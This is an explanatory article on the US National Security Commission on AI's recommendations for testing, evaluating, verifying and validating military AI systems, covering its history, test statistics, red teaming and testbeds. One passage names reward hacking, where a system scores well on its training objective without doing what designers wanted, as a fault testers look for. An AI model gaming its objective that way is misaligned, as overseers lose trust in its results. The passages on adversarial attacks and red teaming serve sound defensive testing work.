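# The US National Security Commission on AI's recommendations for testing and evaluation capacity

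## What was the Commission, and how did the Pentagon test new systems?

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI, or "the Commission") was a temporary, independent body that advised the US Congress and the President on artificial intelligence between 2019 and 2021. Congress created it in 2018 with fifteen members from technology companies, research institutes and government. Much of its final report, published in March 2021, concerns competition with China. The report also sets out a plan for the testing standards, test ranges, tools and staff that the government would need before it could decide when to trust an AI system. The Commission wrote that plan mainly with the Defense Department in mind, and the department already had a long-established way of testing what it bought.

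### Creation and mandate

On August 13, 2018, President Trump signed the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019, part of a series of annual acts that set defense policy. Section 1051, *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, created the Commission as an independent body in the executive branch to review advances in AI, machine learning and "associated technologies". The American Institute of Physics (AIP) named Representative Elise Stefanik of New York as the key lawmaker behind the provision. C4ISRNET's *Googlers headline new commission on AI and national security* reported that the Commission had $10 million and 22 months to do its work.

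Introductory slides in NSCAI's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a set of papers that the Electronic Privacy Information Center obtained through a records request, list ten topics in the Commission's broad mandate. They include US competitiveness, foreign investment, research funding, the recruitment of talent, the ethics of military AI and the sharing of training data. One item covers the risks of military use, including the law of armed conflict and the danger of escalation. The last covers anything else relevant to the common defense. None of the ten mentions testing by name, so the Commission took up the subject on its own initiative.

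The Commission was an advisory body with no authority to build a test range, issue a binding standard or order a military service to test anything. The law directed it to consider "methods and means" for advancing AI in the service of national security, and it made recommendations to Congress and the President. A recommendation took effect only if Congress put it into law or a department adopted it.

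### Members and timetable

Congressional committee leaders from both parties chose twelve of the fifteen members, the Defense Department chose two, and the Commerce Department chose one. Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011, chaired the Commission. Inside Defense noted that he already advised the Pentagon on AI as chairman of its Defense Innovation Board. The vice chair, Robert Work, was a former deputy secretary of defense.

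Four more members held senior posts at large technology companies: Safra Catz at Oracle, Andy Jassy at Amazon Web Services, Eric Horvitz at Microsoft and Andrew Moore at Google's cloud AI business. Gilman Louie had founded In-Q-Tel, a CIA-backed venture fund, and Chris Darby ran it. Four came from research and higher education: Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Kenneth Ford of the Florida Institute for Human & Machine Cognition, William Mark of the research institute SRI International and José-Marie Griffiths, president of Dakota State University. The rest were former officials. Jason Matheny had directed the intelligence agencies' research funding body, Mignon Clyburn had sat on the Federal Communications Commission, and Katharina McFarland had spent much of a 30-year career on how the Pentagon buys weapons. Critics questioned the weight of big contractors in this group. Executive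 director Yll Bajraktari wrote in *Letter from the Executive Director* that the staff included civilian and military personnel on loan from federal agencies.

The original plan called for an interim report in May 2019 and a final one in October 2020, but both dates slipped. The Commission started work in March 2019, sent Congress an initial report that July and published its *Interim Report* (2019) in November. The interim report set out seven principles and five lines of effort (research, national security applications, talent, protecting US technology, and cooperation with other countries). The commissioners said they were not yet ready to make final recommendations or rank investments by cost.

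The Commission then began releasing recommendations every quarter, as it became confident in them. It explained in its *First Quarter Recommendations* (NSCAI, 2020), published in March, that holding ideas back for another year would waste the 2020 budget and legislative cycle. Congress was drafting the next defense act, and the memo came with a funding table and proposed legislative language. A second memo followed in July and a third in October. Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2020) told a House subcommittee in their *Joint Written Testimony* that the Commission had made more than 80 recommendations by September 2020.

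The Commission paid more attention to testing over time. Its March memo listed testing among the priorities for federal research money. In July, NSCAI's *Second Quarter Recommendations* (2020) gave testing its own section, with three recommendations to the Defense Department.

The Commission emphasized its openness in the *Preface* to its final report, which lists five public plenary sessions, about 15 hours of streamed deliberation and more than 700 pages of drafts posted for comment. This openness was not entirely voluntary, because the Electronic Privacy Information Center had sued and a judge had ordered the Commission to announce its meetings, open them to the public and release its records, according to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds*. The members unanimously approved the final report and, as Datanami (2021) reported, submitted it on March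 1, 2021.

### How the final report is built

The report is 756 pages long, and its main text has 16 chapters in two parts. The first eight, titled "Defending America in the AI Era", cover threats, the armed forces, intelligence, government staff and the responsible use of AI. The other eight cover economic and technological competition: research funding, immigration and education, patents, microchips, export controls and alliances. The report covers testing mainly in Chapter 7, which is about "justified confidence", meaning trust based on evidence.

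In its contents list, NSCAI's *The Final Report* has a Blueprint for Action for every chapter except Chapter 4, on autonomous weapons. A chapter gives the argument and the main recommendations, while its Blueprint lays out the steps that particular departments and agencies would have to take. Finding out what the Commission asked for on testing therefore requires reading both Chapter 7 and its Blueprint.

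The final report's appendices include draft legislative language, which a committee could copy into a bill with little rewriting, and a table of recommended funding. These gave the Commission a practical way to influence policy that many advisory panels lack. Congress had put some of its earlier proposals into the defense act for fiscal 2021 before the final report appeared.

### The four words in TEVV

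The Commission's name for its subject was TEVV: testing and evaluation, verification and validation. People often run the four words together, but they stand for different activities, and a simple case separates them. Suppose that a team of intelligence analysts wants software that finds trucks in satellite photographs. (The numbers here are invented.)

Testing means running the software under controlled conditions and recording what happens. For example, testers might run it on 1,000 photographs in which people have already marked all 500 trucks. The software might find 450 of the trucks and also flag 60 objects that are not trucks.

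Evaluation means judging what those results mean. The software found 90% of the trucks, and about 88% of the objects it flagged (450 of 510) were trucks. Whether that is good depends on how well a human analyst does on the same photographs, how a rival product scores, and whether the misses are random or concentrated in images taken at dusk.

Verification checks whether a system meets its written specification. If the contract requires software to find at least 85% of trucks in cloudless daylight images, the software passes if it does so on a test set of such images.

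Validation checks whether a system works in its real use. The analysts turn out to be watching a mountain region in winter, where crews park under netting and snow covers the roofs, and the software finds one truck in three. It meets its specification but not the analysts' needs. A system can also miss a number in the contract that turns out not to matter, and still meet its users' needs.

In some branches of engineering, verification can mean proving mathematically that a program always behaves as specified. Such proofs are generally not possible for large AI models, according to an outline for a proposed standard on AI testing from NIST, the US measurement and standards agency. The outline adds that evaluations of these models will often show tendencies or likelihoods instead of definite measures. Verifying the truck finder means testing it on enough photographs of the right kind to make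 the 85% figure credible.

Test results are also used for more than deciding whether a system passes. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, quote a description of TEVV as the activity that produces the evidence for "assurance arguments". These arguments explain, step by step, why someone should rely on a system, and test results support each step.

### Developmental and operational testing

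US military testing before 2021 had two stages, and different people ran them.

Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building the system. The tests are planned by the program office, the team of officers and civilians in charge of a particular purchase. The contractor and the military's own test centers run most of the tests. They check technical performance, such as whether a radar detects a target of a given size at the required distance, or whether an engine survives desert heat. When something fails, the engineers change the design and test again. In 2020 an office under the Pentagon's research and engineering chief oversaw this stage for the whole department.

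In operational testing, the ordinary soldiers, sailors or aircrew who will use a system operate it in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange, often against other troops who play the enemy. The testers assess whether a typical unit can carry out its mission with the system, keep it running, repair it and train new people on it. A radar that meets every technical requirement can still fail operational testing because its display confuses a tired operator.

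Each service has its own agency for this second stage, separate from the program offices. The Air Force, for example, has the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees their work. Congress created the director's office in 1983 to get a judgment from someone with no stake in a program's success. The director, a civilian whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms, approves the operational test plans of major programs and reports the results to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress. By law, a major weapons program may not go beyond a small initial production run until it has completed its first full operational test.

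That rule is one reason the most realistic testing came late, but the order of work mattered more. Military officials first specified the range, speed, payload and reliability a new system needed. The contractor then designed and built it to those requirements, and no one could test the whole system until the contractor handed it over. Software engineers call this sequence "waterfall", since each stage flows into the next and seldom back. In a footnote to the July 2020 memo, NSCAI likewise wrote that the department usually did TEVV in the final stages of development and as a system was being readied for operation.

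This arrangement makes sense for a tank. A tank must be built before anyone can drive it, and an operational test is useful only if the vehicles tested closely resemble the ones that will leave the factory. With fixed requirements, the government also knows what it is paying for, the contractor knows what counts as finished, and the testers know what to measure. But faults that only real users would notice surface when the design is already expensive to change.

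Software fit this model poorly well before AI did, because programmers can change it every week. The Defense Innovation Board titled its 2019 study of military software *Software Is Never Done*, and in 2020 the department opened a separate purchasing route for software, with shorter cycles and more frequent releases. Funding was also an obstacle to continuous testing. NSCAI reported that test resources at the services' laboratories were hard to set up and maintain because funding came project by project, with no stable source for technical support or upkeep.

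### AI in 2020 and 2021

The Commission focused on "narrow" AI, meaning systems that do one job at a time. Its interim report credited deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress, with good results in image classification, object detection, speech recognition and language processing. The report set aside artificial general intelligence (a system able to do all the intellectual tasks that people can), whose arrival experts disputed. In the July 2020 memo, the commissioners expected the Defense Department to begin with narrow AI for defined uses, and thought the department was unlikely to let individual systems learn on their own in the field where safety was at stake.

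The best-known military example was Project Maven, which Work had launched as deputy secretary in 2017 to apply image-recognition software to drone video, so that analysts no longer had to watch every hour of it. In 2018 the department set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to coordinate AI work across the services and get systems into use faster. The center was small by Pentagon standards. According to the March 2020 memo, the department asked for $290 million for it for fiscal 2021, up from $242 million the year before, within a request of $800 million for AI development and another $1.7 billion for AI-enabled autonomy.

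Outside the Pentagon, AI was already becoming more general. In May 2020, two months before the Commission published its testing recommendations, the research company OpenAI released a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Given a few examples in its instructions, GPT-3 could translate, answer questions or write passable prose without further training for each task. Because OpenAI had not built it for a single job, there was no equivalent of the truck finder's contract to test it against.

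Two terms related to this newer kind of system became common in AI policy after the Commission had finished its work. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause serious harm, for example in a cyber attack or in biology, whatever its intended use. *NIST AI EO RFI Comments* (Gruetzemacher, 2024), a public submission to NIST, treated TEVV as the established school of AI testing and such "evals" as a separate one that looks for dangerous abilities the developers did not anticipate. This is one contributor's view, but the distinction is useful because a TEVV team starts from what a system is supposed to do, while dangerous-capability evaluators start from a harm and try to find out whether the model can contribute to it.

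## Why did the Commission think existing tests would not work for AI?

The Commission concluded in Chapter 7 that the testing of older systems was "not sufficient" to show that an AI system would perform as intended, and that AI would need "an entirely new type of TEVV". Its published summary of the chapter, *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, explains the reasons briefly. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) supplied most of the technical detail. Eric Horvitz had led the Commission's work on ethics and responsible AI. Earlier versions of the document were appended to the July 2020 memo and the final report, and the four authors published it separately in April 2021.

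### The argument of Chapter 7

The Commission was concerned that AI systems are often "brittle" at the edges of their competence. A brittle system works well on inputs that resemble its training data but fails abruptly on inputs that differ. The imaginary truck finder, which missed most of the trucks under snow and netting, is brittle in this way. AI systems that classify images or sensor data also report things that are not there (false positives) and miss things that are (false negatives). Military testers had measured both kinds of error in radars for decades, so these errors alone would not have called for new methods.

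Brittleness would be manageable if engineers could predict where it begins. They can calculate many of an aircraft's speed and altitude limits, confirm them in flight and list them in the manual, but nobody has a comparable theory for neural networks. According to Horvitz and colleagues, people usually find out what an AI system can do "by experiment and test, rather than by any predictive analytics". Testers therefore learn much less about the conditions they don't try. NSCAI acknowledged in a footnote that humans and ordinary software have limits too, but said there is less science on why, when and how AI systems fail.

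An enemy can also look for a system's weak spots and exploit them. It might tamper with training data, feed a sensor false signals or find a pattern of paint that stops the software from recognizing a vehicle. A test on randomly chosen photographs estimates how often a system fails when nobody is trying to make it fail, so even an excellent result may be a poor guide to how the system will perform in a war.

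The last step in the argument is that AI systems change. This point comes from *Key Considerations*, not the chapter summary. Performance can degrade as the world comes to differ from the data the engineers used. The engineers then retrain the model, and each retrained version may have new weak spots. Ordinary updates can cause this even in a system that never learns on its own in the field.

A test before fielding therefore covers one version of a system, under the conditions the testers thought of, and perhaps against an opponent less inventive than the real one. The Pentagon's two-stage sequence put its most realistic test near the end, when it would accurately assess a version that the developer might soon replace. So the Commission wanted testing to run continuously through design, development and use, with the frameworks and test ranges to support it. It also warned that if AI systems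 routinely failed, leaders would not adopt them, operators would not use them and Congress would stop paying for them.

### Justified confidence

The Commission asked for "justified confidence" rather than certainty. It took the phrase from an international standard on software assurance, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2019), which defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". A claim here is a precise statement that is either true or false. It specifies a property of the system, the limits within which that property should stay, the acceptable uncertainty, and the conditions and length of time for which the statement applies.

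A claim might be that the truck finder will miss no more than 15% of trucks in cloudless daylight photographs of one province over the next six months, with 95% confidence. An assurance case is a written argument for such a claim, together with its evidence and assumptions.

These definitions help to explain why it is hard to vouch for AI. A claim about a system is only as good as its stated conditions, and testers cannot state those conditions well if they cannot find the system's limits. The claim may also stop being true as soon as the developer replaces the model or the season changes.

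The standard does not cover assurance for services operated and managed on an ongoing basis, which excludes some uses of AI. A second edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), replaced the first in December 2025, and a catalogue summary, ISO's *Systems and software engineering*, contains the same exclusion. The standard covers a detector that an army buys and installs, but may not cover software that a vendor hosts and keeps updating.

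The Commission also adopted the standard's point that the more people depend on a system, the stronger grounds they need for confidence in it. This led it to ask "how much confidence in the machine is enough confidence?" The commissioners gave no number, treating the answer as a judgment about acceptable risk in a given situation. They wanted the people who use AI to understand the trade-offs well enough to make that judgment. An error rate that is tolerable when software sorts photographs for an analyst to check could be unacceptable when the software helps to choose targets.

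Testers, operators and senior officials also need different kinds of confidence in a system, according to *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of a National Academies study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF). Testers set conditions for releasing a system. Operators care less about controlled tests than about whether it works in the field and what happens when it breaks down. Officials who approve a weapon want to know how it could fail and what the consequences would be. The study committee expected users to gain confidence gradually, becoming more willing to rely on a system for riskier tasks after it performed well on low-risk ones. People probably do behave this way, but under the standard's definition, good performance in one set of conditions supports a claim about another only to the extent that the conditions match.

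### How many trials would be enough?

A small calculation shows how much testing is needed to be confident in a system. (The example and its numbers are illustrative and do not come from the Commission.) Suppose a vendor has rebuilt the truck finder, and the analysts want evidence that it misses fewer than 1% of trucks. The testers show it photographs that each contain one truck, and it passes only if it misses none.

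If the true failure rate is p, the chance that the software gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers want a flawless run to be unlikely, with a probability of 5% or less, if the software is really no better than the 1% limit. They therefore need the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is at most 0.05:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.01) ≈ 298.1, which rounds up to 299 trials.

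After 299 successes in a row, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. To show a rate below 0.1%, they need 2,995 successes in a row. As a rule of thumb, the number of trials needed is about three divided by the failure rate they want to rule out.

A zero-failure test also often rejects systems that meet the requirement. Software with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only about a 22% chance of passing all 299 trials. If the testers decide in advance to allow one failure, they need 473 trials for the same confidence. The developer must either build software that far exceeds the requirement or accept a longer test.

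If the vendor retrains the model every month and nobody can show that last month's results still apply, the testers have to start again each time, which takes 3,588 trials a year for the 1% claim and 35,940 for the 0.1% claim. This may take little time with stored photographs. The National Academies committee reported that one developer's evaluation system for Project Maven cut the time to assess a vendor's model from months to hours, using test data that the vendors had not seen. However, such tools checked the accuracy of models in isolation. A trial with a real crew, aircraft and troops playing the enemy takes days to arrange, and no test center could stage 299 of them a month, which is one practical argument for simulation.

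The arithmetic also depends on the trials resembling real use. Suppose the software passes all 299 trials on clear daylight photographs, but in the field 5% of the trucks are covered by snow and netting, and it misses two out of three of those. Those trucks alone give it a field miss rate of about 3.3%, more than three times the limit. The 95% confidence applied only to the kind of photograph the testers had drawn. Similarly, 299 near-identical photographs from a few flights over the same road amount to far fewer than 299 independent trials, and adding more photographs of the same kind would not solve either problem.

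### The practices in *Key Considerations*

Horvitz and colleagues wrote for US national security agencies and described their recommendations as a minimum for responsible practice. They say that a test set should represent the environment in which the system will work, and that testers should vary it in realistic ways to see how much performance changes. Testers should also look for blind spots and record where the data came from, what error thresholds they used and what they assumed. Horvitz and colleagues warn in a footnote that a test set may still not fully represent real use. They therefore recommend new tests whenever an agency moves a system to another setting, since even different lighting can invalidate the old results.

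A machine learning system can be accurate on average and still make a baffling mistake on a particular case. The document cites a remark by John Launchbury of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, that machine learning is "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable". Testers therefore have to measure more than average accuracy, and robustness testing covers natural variation, deliberate attack and conditions outside the normal range. Where failure would be serious, testers also have to check the safety mechanisms around the AI. For example, if the system is supposed to detect an error and switch to a simpler backup, they have to trigger the error and see whether the switch happens.

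Engineers continue this work after fielding by monitoring the system. They build it to record detailed traces of its inputs and outputs, then look for "distributional shift", a change in the data that the system receives. With the truck finder, they might notice in November that the photographs are whiter than those in the test set and that the software is reporting fewer trucks per image. The trucks may have gone, or the software may be missing them, and an analyst has to check a sample of images to find out which. Recording also takes storage and bandwidth, and NSCAI noted that spies can gain access through the monitoring equipment.

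#### Systems joined together

Most military uses would combine several systems. Horvitz and colleagues describe a pipeline in which one system tracks and classifies objects, a second ranks them as targets and a third matches weapons to the targets. Each might pass its own test, but the combination can still behave badly because a later system relies on unwritten assumptions about an earlier one's output. For example, if the tracker normally reports high certainty only for clear sightings, the designers of the ranking tool may treat high certainty as a sign of a good target. An improved tracker that also reports high certainty for partly hidden vehicles would then change the ranking. Horvitz and colleagues call such effects emergent, meaning that they belong to the whole and not to any part.

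They propose testing the whole pipeline and stressing the connections in particular, by using extreme inputs and deliberately violating the designers' assumptions. This works only for combinations that somebody has planned. They accept that if troops connect their system to an ally's during an operation, no earlier test covers the result, and part of the confidence must then come from watching the combined system as it runs.

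Adding a second AI model as a check does not easily solve the problem either. If two models each fail once in 100 cases and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 cases. But two models trained on similar photographs may miss the same truck, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The National Academies committee, drawing on a presentation by the chip company NVIDIA, reported that there was no known way to analyze such failures in deep neural networks. NVIDIA's alternative paired a network with software that follows written rules and let a separate module choose between their answers. Engineers would still have to show that the network and the software are independent enough to justify the low combined failure rate.

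#### People and red teams

Because people will use most of these systems, Horvitz and colleagues recommend measuring the performance of the person and the machine as a team. An analyst who relies on the truck finder may stop looking closely at photographs in which it found nothing, so the pair could do worse than their separate accuracy figures suggest. Horvitz and colleagues warn against this habit, known as automation bias, and against assuming that a human supervisor will catch the machine's mistakes. Small design choices also matter, and they cite experiments in which the order of information shaped how intelligence analysts interpreted it. The right benchmark for the team may therefore be the best performance of an unaided person or of the existing team.

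Red teaming, the last major practice, covers both intentional and unintentional failures. For intentional failures, the red team acts as an attacker, persistently trying to break the system and make it violate the rules for its behavior. For unintentional failures, testers work thoroughly through a long list of realistic operating conditions. Possible faults include reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its training objective without doing what its designers wanted. Few people had the skills for this work in 2021, so the authors suggested that a military service or intelligence agency set up a shared red-team community to serve many projects.

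The Commission acknowledged that there were no common metrics for whether an AI system would perform as intended, and that basic terms such as fairness and explainability still lacked settled definitions. It wanted further research on how to test combined systems and how to keep testing through repeated updates. Its case for continuous testing depended on both, so it was asking agencies to adopt a practice whose methods were partly unfinished.

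### Which of these problems are new?

Several of the difficulties are older than machine learning. Nobody can try every possible input to an ordinary program either. Conventional software also changes often, and programmers have long rerun old tests on each new version, a practice called regression testing. Hackers attack conventional software too. Horvitz and colleagues note that engineers had worked for years on systems made up of other systems, and that the Pentagon had been building weapons that react faster than a person can since the 1980s. Chance affects other systems as well. A missile does not hit every time, and the sample-size calculation above works for missiles as well as for image recognition.

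Machine learning makes some of these old problems harder. A tester can read an ordinary program's code. If the program sounds an alarm below 500 feet, the code contains that number, and the tester can try 499 and 501. A neural network has no such line of code. The requirement is also harder to write, because engineers often use machine learning when nobody can spell out the rule, such as what makes a shape in a photograph a truck. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), the summary of the Air Force study, calls knowing what requirements to test against a fundamental and persistent challenge.

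A programmer who fixes an error in ordinary code can often limit the change to a few lines and work out what else it affects. Retraining a neural network adjusts many of its parameters at once, so a model that has learned to recognize trucks under snow may get worse at recognizing trucks in shadow. Rerunning the old tests catches some of these new errors, but passing them is weaker evidence about the cases they leave out. AI systems can also be attacked in more ways, since an enemy can corrupt the training data or paint a vehicle without breaking into a computer.

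On the whole, the evidence supports a narrower claim than the Commission's call for an "entirely new type" of testing. The National Academies committee held that the basic principles of systems engineering that had served the Air Force for 75 years apply equally to AI and are the right place to start. But it listed major differences, including the central role of data, behavior that testers can describe only statistically, and the lack of a clear line between developmental and operational testing. The committee's chapter on testing goes further, concluding that processes built around that line fail when the Air Force applies them to AI. The committee had read the Commission's report and endorsed its call for continuous testing, so its opinion is not wholly independent. But it also heard from test officials and companies, and the changes it wanted were mostly in the timing, data and tools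 of testing.

For systems critical to a mission or to safety, the committee agreed with the Pentagon's operational test office that each substantial update needs a small operational test before release, which testers could run in a realistic simulation. It expected later versions to need less testing in most cases, depending on how much had changed. That would reduce the monthly testing in the truck example, but only if the earlier trials still count as evidence about the retrained model, which is difficult to establish for neural networks. An official from the test office told the committee that the office's established test designs were insufficient for AI and that it did not yet have equally proven replacements.

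## What testing capacity did it ask for?

In July 2020 the Commission sent the Defense Department three recommendations on testing: a common framework for testing AI, shared tools for building testbeds, and separate testbeds for commercial products. A testbed is a controlled setting, physical or simulated, for trying out and measuring a system. The Commission's final report, in March 2021, added recommendations on test ranges, how the military writes requirements, standards from NIST, and the systems that agencies such as the FBI use on the American public. Most of these requests were for things that many projects could share. A single project rarely has the money or the incentive to build a test range for others.

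### A common testing framework

The Commission wanted each part of the Defense Department to be able to understand another part's test results and compare them with its own, so in the July 2020 memo it recommended a department-wide framework for testing AI. The Secretary of Defense would appoint a lead organization with the right expertise and give it resources. That organization would draw on the department's existing testers and finish the framework within six months of getting the task.

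The Commission listed eight things that the framework should do. The first was to set up a process for writing requirements that testers can check and that describe realistic use. A checkable requirement for the truck finder would specify the share of trucks it must find, the season and weather, how much of a truck may be hidden, and how many false reports the analysts can tolerate. "Find vehicles in satellite photographs" would not qualify, because nobody could tell when a product had met it. The Commission wanted the limits in a requirement drawn broadly, so that they would guide developers without ruling out new ideas.

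The framework would also supply methods and metrics for checking such requirements, including those on ethics, robustness and resistance to attack, and would set quality standards for training and test data. It would call for retesting after a move to a new use or setting, or after enough time had passed. Testers would build the users' actual workflow into their tests. They would start with the AI component alone, then test the larger system, its interface with human users, and finally operations in which several people and AI systems interact. The framework would have to stay flexible enough for missions whose requirements change.

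The Commission also encouraged modular designs with standard points where testers can attach a test harness, which is software that feeds inputs into a component and records the outputs. If all image detectors use the same input and output formats, one harness can test them all. Otherwise, testers have to write a new harness for each vendor's product, which makes continuous testing too expensive to sustain.

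The memo's example of a shared set of tests was object detection in overhead imagery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that product A finds 92% of trucks in summer photographs and 60% in winter ones, while product B finds 85% and 83%. If two commands had each tested one product on their own photographs, neither would know that B is the better choice for winter. The Commission thought such a comparison would also help if an enemy learned how to fool product A, because the department would already know what the alternatives are and how well they work.

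It is hard to tailor tests to each mission and still get comparable results, because comparison requires everyone to run the same test. NSCAI proposed a common core that each application area could adapt, rather than a one-size-fits-all framework. This is a sensible compromise, although it leaves the lead organization to decide how large the core should be. The six-month deadline also looks optimistic, since the Commission wrote in the same memo that many of the necessary testing methods still required significant research. Six months might be enough to agree on vocabulary, procedures and a format for results, but hardly on metrics that nobody had yet developed.

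The department could have built on existing work. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence had recently launched a National AI Engineering Initiative with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and a University of Maryland laboratory. The initiative was to produce a research plan for AI engineering that included verification and validation, and the Commission thought the framework would benefit from it. The framework would consist mainly of documents and agreements, so a leader whom the services would follow mattered more than a large budget.

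### Tools for building testbeds

To give the department somewhere to run the tests, NSCAI also recommended a common set of tools that any service or laboratory could use to assemble a testbed for its own kind of system. The Secretary of Defense would again appoint a lead, this time to write a roadmap and an implementation plan and then oversee the work. The Commission set no deadline.

To see how the tools fit together, suppose an Army laboratory is testing software that drives a supply vehicle over rough ground. The team takes a simulator from the shared set instead of writing one, and loads a digital twin of the vehicle, a computer model that reproduces the real machine's behavior. It generates synthetic data, such as artificial camera images of fog and dust, for conditions it has few recordings of. Next it puts a real vehicle on a track while a computer feeds the software's sensors simulated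 obstacles and traffic. Instruments inside the software record what it detected and why it braked. The developers use these recordings to correct the software, and the team runs the same scenarios on the new version.

The Commission expected this approach to allow realistic testing earlier, when faults cost less to fix. It wanted tools for AI on land, at sea, in the air and in space, and for both AI that runs in data centers and AI built into hardware. Units in the field would get abridged versions to check a system's performance on the spot. The Commission also recommended a repository of large and varied data sets for the testbeds, with automated steps for collecting, labeling and posting new material. The memo separately proposed a catalog of all the department's data, which would have helped testers find data that other offices already had.

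The Commission suggested Tesla as a model for systems already in use. Tesla collects data from its customers' vehicles, updates its models in a controlled environment, and tests each update before sending it to the whole fleet. A military service could do the same with vehicles or drones, which would let them improve without learning unsupervised in the field. But Tesla has many cars on public roads, and they can send data back to the company at night. An army may have a few dozen of a given machine, may not see its enemy's latest equipment until a war begins, and cannot count on a data link that the enemy is trying to jam.

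Some of the necessary work had already begun. The Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center, which oversees the department's test ranges, was planning a new range for autonomy and AI. The Joint AI Center was adding testing tools to its Joint Common Foundation, a shared platform for developing AI. The Air Force had built Platform One, a software service for DevSecOps, which combines development, security checks and operation in one continuous process. In May 2020 the department's chief information officer approved Platform One as a provider for the other military services, and NSCAI thought the department could copy it. The common tool set would support these efforts, and the lead organization would try to keep them from diverging.

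### Where the money would come from

Project-by-project funding, which the Commission had criticized, hurts shared simulators most, because every project would benefit from one but none has a reason to pay for its upkeep after its own tests are over. NSCAI advised the department only to explore ways of securing steady investment across the services' laboratories and warfare centers (the Navy's engineering and test establishments). The memo was more specific about two smaller fixes to the budget rules.

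One repair concerned a fund that laboratory directors control. Under section 219 of the defense act for fiscal year 2009, a laboratory can set aside a small percentage of its funds, or add a service charge of up to 4% to the bills of customers such as program offices, and spend the money on its own priorities, such as research or equipment. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that this money had paid for 39% of the laboratories' infrastructure investment between fiscal years 2013 and 2015.

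But the law capped spending on each infrastructure project at $6 million, and laboratories could not carry the money over from one year to the next. A laboratory charging the full 4% would need $150 million of customers' work in a single year to raise $6 million from the service charge alone. At 2%, the rate the Government Accountability Office (Congress's auditor) found at Navy laboratories in 2018, it would need $300 million. The auditors also found that the Army charged 2% to 3% and the Air Force charged nothing.

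The Commission asked Congress to raise the cap so that laboratories could buy equipment and testbeds for AI. It suggested that Congress might also require all laboratories to collect the full 4%, so that those charging more than their neighbors would no longer be at a disadvantage. The department's comptroller, its chief budget official, would set up accounts in which laboratories could save for larger projects. These changes would have let more laboratories afford a testbed, but they reserved no money for testing, so a laboratory could still have spent its savings on building repairs.

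The other fix concerned the categories into which Congress divides defense money. Research, development, purchasing and operations each have their own funds, with rules on how they can be spent. This suits a missile, which moves through the categories once, but software for finding trucks moves back and forth between them, because each retraining and the tests that follow are partly maintenance and partly new development. The department had chosen nine programs, including Project Maven, to try out a single budget category covering the whole life of a piece of software, with its modifications and assurance.

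NSCAI asked Congress to fund the trial and the department to add an early-stage AI research effort in fiscal year 2022, because all nine programs were already past that stage. The House Appropriations Committee had approved eight of the nine by the time the memo came out. The trial may have been the more useful of the two changes for continuous testing, because a team that retests a model every month needs money it can spend at every stage.

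### Testbeds for commercial products

The Pentagon also had to judge AI that private companies were already selling. For this, NSCAI recommended third-party testbeds, which the Pentagon would pay for and outside organizations would run. The main candidates were the 11 federally funded research and development centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and the 14 university-affiliated research centers that the Pentagon sponsored. Universities or not-for-profit organizations run these centers under long-term government contracts. NSCAI valued their expertise and their freedom from profit motives and conflicts of interest.

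Each testbed would identify typical military tasks that AI could help with, evaluate commercial and academic products on them, and report the tasks that no product could do and that companies were not working on. For example, a testbed for damage assessment might collect aerial photographs of bombed runways, run six companies' image software on them, and find that two products could count craters but none could estimate their depth. The department could then buy one of the two and spend its research money on estimating depth. NSCAI saw these results as a guide to future investment. It also wanted the testbeds to support the offices that already scouted for commercial technology, such as the Defense Innovation Unit, without duplicating their work.

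Project funding is poorly suited to evaluating products that no program has yet decided to buy, because there is no project to charge. This is presumably why the Commission asked the department to fund these testbeds directly. In 2016 the Defense Business Board, another advisory panel, had already recommended that the federally funded centers vet and prototype new technology from industry.

The testers in this proposal would be third parties only in the sense that they were independent of the vendor, since they would work for the buyer. That arrangement suits deciding whether a product is good enough to buy. It was not designed to find out whether the department was misusing the product or had bought something that harmed people outside the department, and it would be weaker for that purpose.

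### The final report's four tasks

By March 2021, the Commission had settled on four testing tasks for the Defense Department. In its summary of Chapter 7, it asked the department to establish a testing framework and a culture of continuous testing, make testing tools more readily available, update or create live, virtual and constructive test ranges, and restructure its requirements processes. The framework and the tools came from the July memo. The four tasks do not include testbeds for commercial products.

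#### Framework and culture

A "culture" of testing is harder to order than a framework, but the memo had already suggested one way to create it. The Commission wanted the services to normally develop AI in mixed teams of AI specialists, subject experts, purchasing officials and users. It cited a Navy organization called the AI DevRon, which was accountable for a product from start to finish, including its requirements, purchase, testing, delivery and monitoring. A team like this has good reason to test early, because it will have to deal with any faults it misses.

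The team also has a stake in the product's success. The Pentagon's operational test office exists to keep people with such a stake from making the final judgment. The team can test continuously without undermining that purpose if an independent tester still examines the important releases, but a department that copied the Navy's model without this check would lose a safeguard it already had.

#### Test ranges

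A live, virtual and constructive range combines real equipment, people in simulators and forces that exist only in a computer. In a test of an AI-controlled scout drone, the live part might be one real drone flying over a desert. The virtual part could be two pilots in simulators hundreds of miles away, whose aircraft appear to the drone to be flying beside it. The constructive part could be 40 enemy vehicles and a radio jammer that a computer generates. The drone's software receives one combined picture and has to respond to all of it.

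Testers can repeat a simulated scenario many times, change one detail each time and include situations too dangerous or expensive to stage. This is the most promising way to address the sample-size problem that monthly retraining creates.

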